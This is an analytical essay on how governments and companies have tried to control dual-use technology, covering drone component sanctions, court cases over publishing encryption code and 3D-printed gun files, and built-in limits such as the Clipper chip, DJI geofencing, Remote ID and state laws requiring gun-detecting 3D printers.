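Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, most of them small and dependent on Chinese components. A four-rotor drone needs four motors, so production on that scale required more than eight million. Ukrainian companies responded to the Chinese restrictions by stockpiling, buying through other countries and making more parts themselves. In March 2025 one of them, Vyriy Drone, delivered its first batch of 1,000 attack drones built from Ukrainian components, though some of the materials and chips in those components still came from abroad. Ukraine had averaged that many drones every four hours or so in 2024. Small workshops could make frames, antennas, radios and flight controllers, so production of these moved to Ukraine fairly quickly. Motors, battery cells and thermal cameras took longer.

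Russia went through the same process with larger drones. It first bought Shaheds from Iran, then assembled them from Iranian kits at a factory in Alabuga, in Tatarstan. By August 2025, 90 per cent of the production stages took place there or at other Russian plants, according to Ukrainian intelligence estimates reported by CNN.

Western governments tried to stop the supply of electronics. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, took apart Iranian drones that had fallen in Ukraine in 2022 and found that companies based in the United States had made 82 per cent of the components it could identify. Most were ordinary commercial chips with thousands of legitimate buyers. After sanctions tightened, resellers in third countries kept supplying them at higher prices.

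Drone engines should be easier to control than chips because they are bulkier and have fewer makers, but Russia has reportedly kept importing them despite sanctions. Its Garpiya drone, which resembles the Shahed, used an engine from a factory in Xiamen, and the US Treasury sanctioned the manufacturer in October 2024. Reuters reported in July 2025 that a different Chinese company had since begun shipping the engines to Russia, labelled as industrial refrigeration units. The Russian manufacturer had a contract to build more than 6,000 Garpiyas that year, up from 2,000 in 2024. The sanctions changed how the engines were shipped, but investigators could still identify the new intermediary and the false label.

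The hardest component to replace may be the magnets inside the motor. Small, powerful motors need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China produces about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for several of the metals and for magnets containing them. Car factories in Europe and the United States ran short of magnets within weeks. New mines and magnet plants take years to build, but the shortage gave Western governments a strong reason to pay for them.

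## Restricting the publication of code and designs

Controls on parts apply to physical objects, but an encryption program or the design for a 3D-printed gun is a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing. Governments have still tried to stop such files from spreading. They have had to contend with the copies that already exist and, in the United States, with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

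### Philip Zimmermann and PGP

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. A bill before the Senate contained a resolution that communications companies should give the government a way to read messages. Zimmermann's *Author's preface to the book* (1995) describes a rush to publish the program before such software became illegal. Somebody posted PGP on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and copies soon went abroad. Its encryption was far stronger than the export rules allowed, so the posting looked to officials like an unlicensed export of munitions, a felony.

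Federal prosecutors began investigating in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, a news report from that year, describes subpoenas ordering two companies that sold or planned to sell PGP to hand over their records on its distribution abroad. Zimmermann said other people had put the program on the internet. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in the Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann had given it to friends as a political statement.

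The government closed its investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 without charges and would not explain why. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, guessed that prosecutors might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He warned that exporting cryptography was still illegal. The prosecutor, William Keane, advised anyone planning to put encryption online to check with the State Department first. The investigation therefore settled nothing about the law. It may have helped PGP, which Zimmermann believed had become more popular because of press coverage and its "forbidden" flavour.

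### Printing the program as a book

The State Department treated printed code more leniently than code on a disk. It let publishers export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code, but in 1994 it refused the engineer Philip Karn permission to export a disk containing the same code. Zimmermann reasoned that officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. In 1995 MIT Press published the whole source code of PGP on paper, and Zimmermann pointed out that readers could scan it back into a computer.

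Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was soon working on this. *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995) notes that the book's foreword warned that the State Department had not approved it for export, and that international distributors seemed to ignore the warning. Zimmermann's company later used the same method openly. According to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a post to a cryptography mailing list, the company legally exported the source code of PGP 5.0 as a book. People in Europe scanned the pages and converted the images into text, which volunteers then proofread.

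Officials had a reason to treat paper and disks differently, since a computer can run a disk's contents almost at once, while printed code must first be scanned or typed in. But this extra work delayed foreign users only briefly. Only one group had to do it for each version, and everyone else could copy the result.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented and its source code. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. The case changed names as responsibility for encryption moved between departments, so *Bernstein v. Department of State* and *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* are the same dispute.

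In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, test them and review one another's work, so the majority treated it as expression and held that rules requiring authors to get an official's permission before publishing violated the First Amendment. The dissenting judge regarded encryption code as a tool whose ultimate purpose was to scramble messages.

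The decision lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing (Department of Justice, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999), and on 30 September the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (Hug, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). That panel never ruled. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the trial court dismissed the case in 2003 because the government had made no concrete threat against him. People often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but the appeals ruling has no force as precedent.

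Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The decision is binding precedent for federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

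The Sixth Circuit left room for the government to restrict code. It told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction survives if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It did not decide whether the export rules met that test. In 2001 a third appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, applied the same test to a ban on a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but upheld the ban because Congress had aimed it at what the program did.

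### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within two days. The State Department then ordered the company to take the files down, reasoning that posting them where foreigners could download them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company complied, but users had already put copies on file-sharing sites. The department took about two years to decide formally which files its rules covered.

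Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for an order allowing it to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused in 2016 by two votes to one, without deciding whether the rules violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would harm the company temporarily, while wrongly allowing them online would leave them there essentially for ever. That argument is strong for an unreleased design but much weaker for the Liberator, which had already been circulating for three years. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the government was using export law to censor speech inside the United States.

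The government settled the case in June 2018, although it had not lost. The State Department agreed to let the company publish and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. Officials had already proposed moving most non-military guns, and their technical data, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's looser rules. The company reposted its files at the end of July. Several states sued within days, and Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the permission to publish, largely because he found that the department had changed the Munitions List without giving Congress the required notice.

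The Commerce Department took over regulation of these files in 2020. Its rule requires a licence to post a file for making a gun, frame or receiver if the file can go straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. As with the old rule on finished frames, a publisher can avoid the requirement by stopping one step short, in this case by posting a design that the reader has to convert with ordinary software.

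### New Jersey's law

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files offline and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers files that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component. It applies to senders anywhere, and the penalty is five to ten years in prison whether the file is sold or given away. A separate provision bans unlicensed printing.

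Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 but began screening visitors. It now refuses people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence, and everyone outside the United States.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged New Jersey's measures. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years over which should hear the case. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the case. The opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause 2026) resolves two other claims before turning to the free-speech claim.

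The plaintiffs argued that the law infringed a right to make guns under the Second Amendment. But none of them alleged that they had tried to print a gun and been unable to, so they had no injury to sue over. They also argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. The judges answered that whether the law applies depends on what the file can do, not on the recipient's skill, and that a jury can decide this as a question of fact. Under this reading, the law does not cover a history of the Liberator or a text file about gun legislation.

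On free speech, the court separated coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies, from protection, meaning whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. Earlier cases had often treated these as one question. The plaintiffs argued that all code is speech and therefore always covered. The judges agreed that code can be covered, but held that a court cannot assume it is, because a program, unlike a musical score, can be used purely to carry out a task without expressing anything. They borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery but is not protected speech.

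As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that their files were information. The judges replied that aeronautical charts also convey information, yet courts have treated them as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

The court therefore required judges to look at the particular code and consider:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it;
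- who is communicating with whom, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The plaintiffs lost because their complaint lacked detail. It listed file formats without explaining which files could program a printer, so the court could not tell which ones the law restricted. It also asserted, without supporting facts, that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add details, but they declined, probably because they wanted a ruling that all code is speech. The Third Circuit did not consider whether New Jersey's reasons justified the law.

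Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* goes further in its title than the judges did. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames the loss on legal technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts, but the gaps were real and the plaintiffs could have filled them. Bernstein had won with evidence of how cryptographers used source code, and gun designers who modify and criticise one another's work could offer similar evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for their code.

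### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the foundation asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to hear the case, No. 26-184. Their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. Under *Junger*, a court accepts that code is speech, then weighs what the code does when it examines the government's reasons for restricting it. The Third Circuit instead requires the publisher to prove that the code is expressive before the government has to justify the restriction. The lawyers add that gun files do not run by themselves, since a user still needs other software, a printer, materials and judgement.

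The disagreement already affects other cases. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's list of considerations and denied temporary relief to CTRLPew, which publishes material on 3D-printed guns.

New Jersey first waived its right to reply. The Court asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). By 2 December the justices had not decided whether to take the case. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), published on a gun-rights site, notes that a single justice can request a response, so the request is only a faint sign of interest. The petition also asks which court should have heard the case, and the justices could answer that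 question without addressing code.

Even if the Court adopted the *Junger* approach, Defense Distributed could lose. New Jersey would have to justify its law, but *Corley* shows that a ban on functional code can survive. The plaintiffs would argue that the law should face a stricter test because it singles out files by subject. The ruling would also matter outside gun law, for example if a state tried to stop a company from releasing the weights of an AI model.

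### Laws in other countries

Countries without an equivalent of the First Amendment have gone further and criminalised mere possession of the files. The Australian state of New South Wales did so in 2015. Possessing a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine carries up to 14 years in prison there, unless the person is licensed to make guns. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner meant to print anything. Singapore's Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Act, passed in 2021, also prohibits unauthorised possession of gun blueprints.

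Canada added a narrower offence to its Criminal Code in December 2023. Prosecutors must show that someone possessed or accessed the data in order to manufacture or traffic guns, or distributed it knowing that others intended to use it that way. The maximum sentence is ten years. A journalist or researcher who downloads a design to study it faces much less legal risk in Canada than in New South Wales.

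The European Commission's February 2026 proposal to harmonise gun penalties would also cover gun design files. At present, sharing a file can be a crime in one member state and legal in another. Common offences would help police cooperate across borders, but they would not apply to a website in the United States.

### Whether bans make files scarce

Nobody seems to have measured how easy gun files are to find before and after a ban, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests bans do not make a popular file scarce. PGP spread around the world during a criminal investigation. The Liberator stayed online after its publisher withdrew it. The DVD program in *Corley* remained easy to find after the courts banned it from the defendant's site, and protesters printed its code on T-shirts.

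The FGC-9, the most common hybrid gun in the cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected, is an even harder case for supporters of bans. Its main designer, who used the pseudonym JStark1809, lived in Germany, where making such a gun without permission was already a serious crime. He and his collaborators released the design in 2020. German police searched his home the following year and he died shortly afterwards, but the files kept circulating. Hybrids were also the most common type of printed gun in Oceania, although New South Wales had banned the possession of blueprints years earlier.

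Bans influence identifiable hosts that have something to lose. New Jersey got Defense Distributed to take down its files in 2018 and later to screen out the state's residents, and the attorney general also pressed the company's internet providers to drop it. But Defense Distributed is unusually visible and wants to publish legally and win in court. Its lawyers report millions of downloads of the files it published in 2012 and 2013 and briefly in 2018, and a New Jersey resident can get copies from a friend in another state or from a less scrupulous site.

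Large general-purpose sites have often restricted gun designs without a law requiring them to. Thingiverse, a popular library of designs for 3D printers, removed gun parts in December 2012 under its own terms of use. Wilson set up his own site for gun files in response. In 2025 Thingiverse added automatic screening after the Manhattan district attorney asked it to do more. Removals like these probably matter most for casual users, who might print a gun part they came across but would not search for one. They do little to stop enthusiasts, who move to specialised sites where they can also get advice from experienced makers.

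The clearest benefit of a ban is that police can charge people who have a printer and gun designs but have not yet built a weapon. British prosecutors have used an older terrorism offence this way, charging people who possessed printed-gun manuals with having information useful to terrorists. Such convictions may prevent attacks, but they do not show that the files have become harder to get, since every defendant had obtained them. If possession charges rise while police keep seizing printed guns, the law is useful to prosecutors but does little to control supply.

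### Weighing speech against safety

The free-speech objection is strongest against rules that require permission before publication. Bernstein's licence dispute began in 1992, and an appeals court agreed with him seven years later. Defense Distributed waited about two years to learn which of its files needed a licence. Authors stay silent while they wait, whether or not the material is dangerous, and officials have little reason to hurry. A criminal law like New Jersey's at least leaves the decision to a court, but its long prison sentences may deter people from publishing files that a jury would find harmless.

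The safety case for restricting publication is stronger for gun files than it was for encryption. Strong encryption protects its users and their customers, while a file for a printable pistol has fewer public benefits and is mainly useful for making a gun without a serial number. Still, US federal law allows most people to make a gun for their own use, so in many states the file helps its reader do something legal. Printed guns are also a small part of the illegal supply, which limits what restricting files could achieve.

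Supporters of restrictions can reply that designs keep improving, so a ban that came too late to stop the Liberator might still slow later designs if it kept makers from testing and correcting one another's work in public. This is plausible, and a delay would matter more for a design that needs no regulated parts. But the FGC-9's designers worked under false names, and a ban in one country would mostly affect people willing to publish under their real names.

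Canada's offence strikes the better balance. It lets police charge someone who is preparing to make an illegal gun, and it leaves academics like Bernstein and Junger free to publish, since they had no criminal purpose. But a purpose is criminal only if another law bans the intended act. New Jersey already bans unlicensed printing of guns, so it could adopt a similar test. In a state where people may legally print guns for themselves, prosecutors would have to prove that the recipient could not lawfully own a gun or planned to sell it illegally.

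## Building limits into the product

A file for a 3D-printed gun does nothing until a machine prints it. Some legislators have concluded that printers are easier to control than files, and they want 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Governments and companies had already tried similar limits on telephones and drones.

A product can refuse a prohibited use, or it can identify its user so that the authorities can act afterwards. To build in either kind of limit, somebody has to:

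1. Describe the misuse in a form the product can detect, such as a location or a shape.
2. Decide whether the check runs in a chip, in the product's software or on a company's server.
3. Decide who can grant exceptions, and on what evidence.
4. Update the check when rules or designs change.
5. Measure how often it misses a misuse and how often it stops a legitimate use.

A built-in limit is most likely to last if the owner wants it, as most people want the lock on their phone. Other owners may try to remove it, and if it is only software, one capable person can defeat it and share the result. Buyers can also avoid it if rival products lack it. Developers who train AI models to refuse harmful requests face the same difficulties. Signs of failure include poor sales, modified versions in circulation, and misuse that shifts to products without the limit.

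### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting ordinary telephone calls with the 56-bit DES cipher. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts the response from the viewpoint of a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement chip. AT&T adopted it and recalled the DES version, and the government promised to buy a significant quantity. The Clinton administration announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

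Clipper used a stronger cipher with an 80-bit key, and companies could export it freely. In return, the government kept a way to listen:

1. Two telephones agreed on a fresh key for each call.
2. Each chip sent the other a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". It contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with a second key unique to itself.
3. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call and the field. They opened the field with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number.
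4. Two government agencies each held one share of the chip's unique key. Neither share was any use alone, but police could combine them.
5. With the unique key, police recovered the call's key and decrypted the conversation.

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid field, a requirement meant to stop people from leaving the field out. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could not verify that the field contained the call's key. Instead, it checked a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the sending chip calculated from the call's key and other data.

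In 1994 Blaze tested this on Tessera, a card for encrypting computer data that contained a version of the same chip. The card rejected old fields and fields with a single altered bit. But the 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so he could try random fields until one passed, which took about that many attempts. Two people could then use the NSA's strong cipher while the police recorded a field they couldn't use.

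AT&T replied that its telephone, unlike the card, gave users no access to the field. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, maintained that the design had met its basic objective and that private users could choose whether to adopt it. The flaw did not help eavesdroppers, and a criminal who wanted to avoid escrow could buy a different product. The flaw was still embarrassing because it meant the chip could not guarantee police access, which was its purpose.

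Few people wanted the product. AT&T's telephone device, which sold for more than $1,000, was the only full product any company built on the system. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. By then, programmers could add encryption to software at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip. The key database would also have been an attractive target for spies, and customers had to trust a cipher the NSA had designed in secret.

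### What ended key escrow

The policy continued after the chip as "key recovery", which let private companies hold the keys. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 of the 55 people they approached who had been involved in the dispute, in early 2021. They concluded that the industry's fear of losing foreign sales ended the policy. Companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products whose keys the American government could obtain. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

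Events abroad supported the companies' argument. In May 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it that October. Without an international escrow system, American products with escrow would have competed against foreign products without it.

Other explanations have some support. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that court rulings against the encryption rules were the main cause, although McConnell said the policy papers sent to the president never treated those cases as material. A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields emphasised opposition in Congress. None of the interviewees thought Blaze's discovery had been decisive, and the policy continued for about three years after it.

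The recollections of eleven people after more than two decades are modest evidence, especially since several of them had lobbied against the policy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, also said that nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim about foreign sales. But the rival explanations are partly about different events. The chip's price and distrust of its design are enough to explain why customers did not buy Clipper. The commercial argument better explains why officials later gave up on escrow in any form.

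### Britain's demand to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. With the setting on, Apple does not hold the keys to most of a customer's backups, photos and notes, so it cannot give the police readable copies. The government acted under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which generally forbids companies to reveal such orders. The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February and reported that it covered customers worldwide.

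Apple did not build the access. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new order in September, limited to users in Britain.

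Britain therefore got part of what it wanted at home without a special back door, because Apple can read ordinary iCloud backups and hand them over. The outcome resembles that of the 1990s export rules, with the roles reversed. Britons have a weaker product than Americans, and the United States, which once promoted key escrow, objected to another government's version of it. As under those rules, the change mostly affects people who rely on a product's built-in encryption.

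Evidence on how much police lose without such access is mixed. Blaze cites the official American wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never kept them from the evidence. That count covers only live interception, not data in online storage, and few messaging services encrypted everything by default that year. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the criminal and terrorist misuse the NSA had predicted was now arriving.

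### Geofencing in DJI drones

The drone maker DJI began adding geofencing to its drones in about 2013. This software stops them from flying in listed areas. No American law required it. DJI presented it as a safety measure for a time when small drones were new and regulators were still writing the rules.

DJI kept a database of zones, and the drone compared them with its position from satellite navigation. In a warning zone, the pilot saw a message and could continue. In an authorisation zone, such as the airspace some distance from an airport, the drone would not take off until the pilot unlocked it through a verified account. In a restricted zone, such as the area around a major runway, only DJI could unlock it, after the pilot submitted evidence of permission. A drone that reached the edge of a restricted zone in flight would stop there.

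DJI could quickly change its map of restricted areas. After an off-duty government employee crashed one of its drones at the White House in January 2015, the company announced an update to keep its drones out of central Washington. In 2017, while the Islamic State group was using small drones to drop explosives, DJI marked large parts of Iraq and Syria as restricted. Nobody has shown how much this helped. Fighters could use other drones, and people were already sharing modified software that removed DJI's limits.

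Pilots with a legitimate purpose found geofencing a nuisance. DJI's zones did not always match the official ones, and a fire crew with permission to fly could lose time asking a private company to unlock its drone. A rival, Autel, advertised drones without forced geofencing.

On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that it would replace its American geofencing zones with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and show pilots warnings they could dismiss instead of blocking flights. It had begun making similar changes in Europe a year earlier. The company argued that pilots are legally responsible for where they fly and that American regulators had chosen other tools, such as identification broadcasts. It denied a political motive. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed with the change and said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation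 safer.

The announcement came four days after a drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The drone's pilot later pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely. His lawyers said he had relied on the DJI drone's geofencing, which had failed to stop him. The case is evidence that the blocks were unreliable and that some users depended on them. A careless pilot may dismiss a warning, but a block based on a correct map would stop them.

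### Remote ID

The FAA's alternative, Remote ID, which the agency describes as a digital licence plate, identifies the drone and lets it fly. From take-off until shutdown, the drone broadcasts its serial number or a session identifier, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the location of the pilot's controls. It broadcasts over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the information. Only the FAA and authorised agencies can match the identifier to a registered owner.

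Pilots can comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule by flying a drone with the broadcast built in, attaching a separate broadcast module, or flying without either in one of the areas the FAA has approved for this, most of which belong to flying clubs. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and pilots from September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcement against pilots until 16 March 2024 because modules were scarce and it had approved few flying areas. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2022 against a drone racer's claim that it allowed unconstitutional surveillance.

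Official data on compliance are thin. The FAA publishes the number of registered drones, but registration does not show whether a drone is transmitting. Receivers are also of limited use because they detect only the drones that comply. To estimate a compliance rate, investigators would need to count all the drones in an area independently, for example with radar, and compare that count with the number broadcasting.

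In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that the state, local and tribal police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a system to give police quick access to drone owners' details but had no firm date for releasing it. A patrol officer who could see a drone's identifier might therefore have had no quick way to find out who owned it.

Remote ID has an advantage over DJI's geofencing because the law applies to all manufacturers, so a company that complies does not lose customers to one that doesn't. But somebody planning an attack can disable the broadcast or build a drone without it. Remote ID is mainly useful against careless pilots, who are probably responsible for most of the trouble near airports.

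### New York's printer law

On 27 May 2026, New York became the first state to require limits in 3D printers, when its governor signed the state budget. The sales rule, *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a printer in the state without "blocking technology". The printer must check every file and refuse any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. These parts include unfinished frames and receivers, major components, and machine-gun conversion devices.

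The rule does not apply yet. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires two state departments and the state university to convene a working group within 90 days of the section taking effect. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including ways to make the filter harder to evade. The state then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start around mid-2029.

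If the working group reports that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group changes its finding. Meanwhile, state officials may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for companies developing filters. The library would contain the kind of file that New York and New Jersey restrict, so the law requires safeguards against leaks.

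### How California's bill changed

California's AB 2047 began as the stricter measure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the 15 June version, under which the state's Department of Justice would have published performance standards by September 2028, with acceptable rates of missed gun parts and false alarms. Manufacturers would have certified each model, and the state would have published a list of approved printers. The sales ban would have begun in December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling a filter to make guns would have been a crime.

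Senators rewrote the bill in August, removing the fixed dates, the approved list, the penalties and the crime of disabling a filter. LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) records amendments on 17 and 28 August. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the department must check every quarter, from 1 July 2027 at the latest, whether ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards, has published one for blocking technology. If a standard exists and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

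Both chambers passed the bill on 31 August, and it became law on 26 September.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges feasibility | Working group of experts | Department of Justice, from an ASTM standard |
| If blocking is not feasible | No rules until the group changes its finding | Department can stop checking after 1 July 2029 |
| Start of the sales ban if officials use all their time | About mid-2029 | Between mid-2030 and mid-2032 |
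| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only to make props for entertainment |
| Penalties in the law itself | Court orders, damages, and $5,000 per product for gun businesses | None |

The August amendments also removed an exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, medical, car and engineering companies. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from Fabbaloo, a trade site that opposed the bill, suggests that legislators wanted to vote for gun control and let ASTM take the blame if nothing happened. That is speculation, but the final law leaves the main decision to ASTM, which California does not control. Printer makers can join ASTM's committees, so the businesses that would bear the cost could help decide whether there is a standard.

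Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, thinks ASTM is unlikely to write such a standard. *California* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls the bill a "phantom regulation". *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), from Everytown, the bill's sponsor, describes the law as a workable sequence that gives manufacturers time to adapt. It also lists recent cases, including an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom.

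### Whether a printer can recognise a gun part

A filter could compare each file with a list of known gun files or analyse the object's shape. Supporters favour the second method, called geometric matching, which measures features such as dimensions and curves and looks for similar objects in a library. Lieb (2026), in *‘It’s not going to work’*, quotes Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops the technology, as saying geometric search is mature and ready for this use. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to phone apps that identify a plant from a photograph.

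People who print guns can alter a design to avoid detection, a problem that plant-identification apps do not face. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a 3D printing service, explains that exact matching fails after even a trivial change to a file. Geometric matching copes better with small changes, but many gun parts are simple mechanical shapes. A part's purpose often depends on what someone attaches it to, which the file may not show. Critics told Lieb that a filter might mistake a pipe for a barrel, or an S-shaped wall hook for a machine-gun conversion device. Physna's experience with search shows that software can find similar shapes, but a filter's mistake could block a legitimate print, while an irrelevant search result does not prevent anyone from working.

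False alarms matter because very few print jobs are gun parts. Suppose, for illustration, that people start 3 million print jobs a day and that 1 in 100,000 is a gun part. Suppose also that the filter detects 99 per cent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else.

| Jobs per day | Gun parts | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 2,999,970 |
| Blocked | About 30 | About 30,000 |
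| Printed | Fewer than 1 | About 2.97 million |

Only about one blocked job in 1,000 would be a gun part. For even half the blocks to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower. The real numbers are unknown. A filter that looked only for near-copies of popular designs might get close to that rate, but it would miss more altered designs.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. If the owner can ask a person to review the file, the harm is a delay. If the printer reports the file to the police, thousands of innocent people could come under suspicion every day. Neither state's law provides for appeals or for reports to the police, although later rules could. California's June version would have required the state to set acceptable error rates.

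The 99 per cent figure would not last either, since people would adapt to the filter. Testing therefore has to include deliberately changed files. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* is meant for such tests. In January 2026, All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic*, another trade article, argued that no working filter for printers existed yet. It noted that a Spanish company with fewer than eight employees made the product legislators often cited, and found little evidence for the product beyond a press release.

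### Where the check would run

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains why the printer is a poor place for the check. Most printers follow long lists of simple movements that a separate program, the slicer, generates from a 3D model. The list for one plain rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. A cheap printer's small computer cannot turn such a list back into a shape and compare it with a library.

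That leaves two main choices. The printer could send every file to a company's server, which requires an internet connection and exposes private designs. Or it could accept files only from an approved slicer that does the checking. EFF warns that owners would then depend on one company's software, which could stop working with the printer if the company went out of business. In a separate article, EFF argues that companies could extend the system to block replacement parts or toys that infringe copyright.

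Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) argues that small manufacturers could not afford to develop a filter, and that some brands might leave New York. Adafruit, which makes open-source electronics, told 3D Printing Industry that the mandates could harm education and innovation while doing little to stop criminals.

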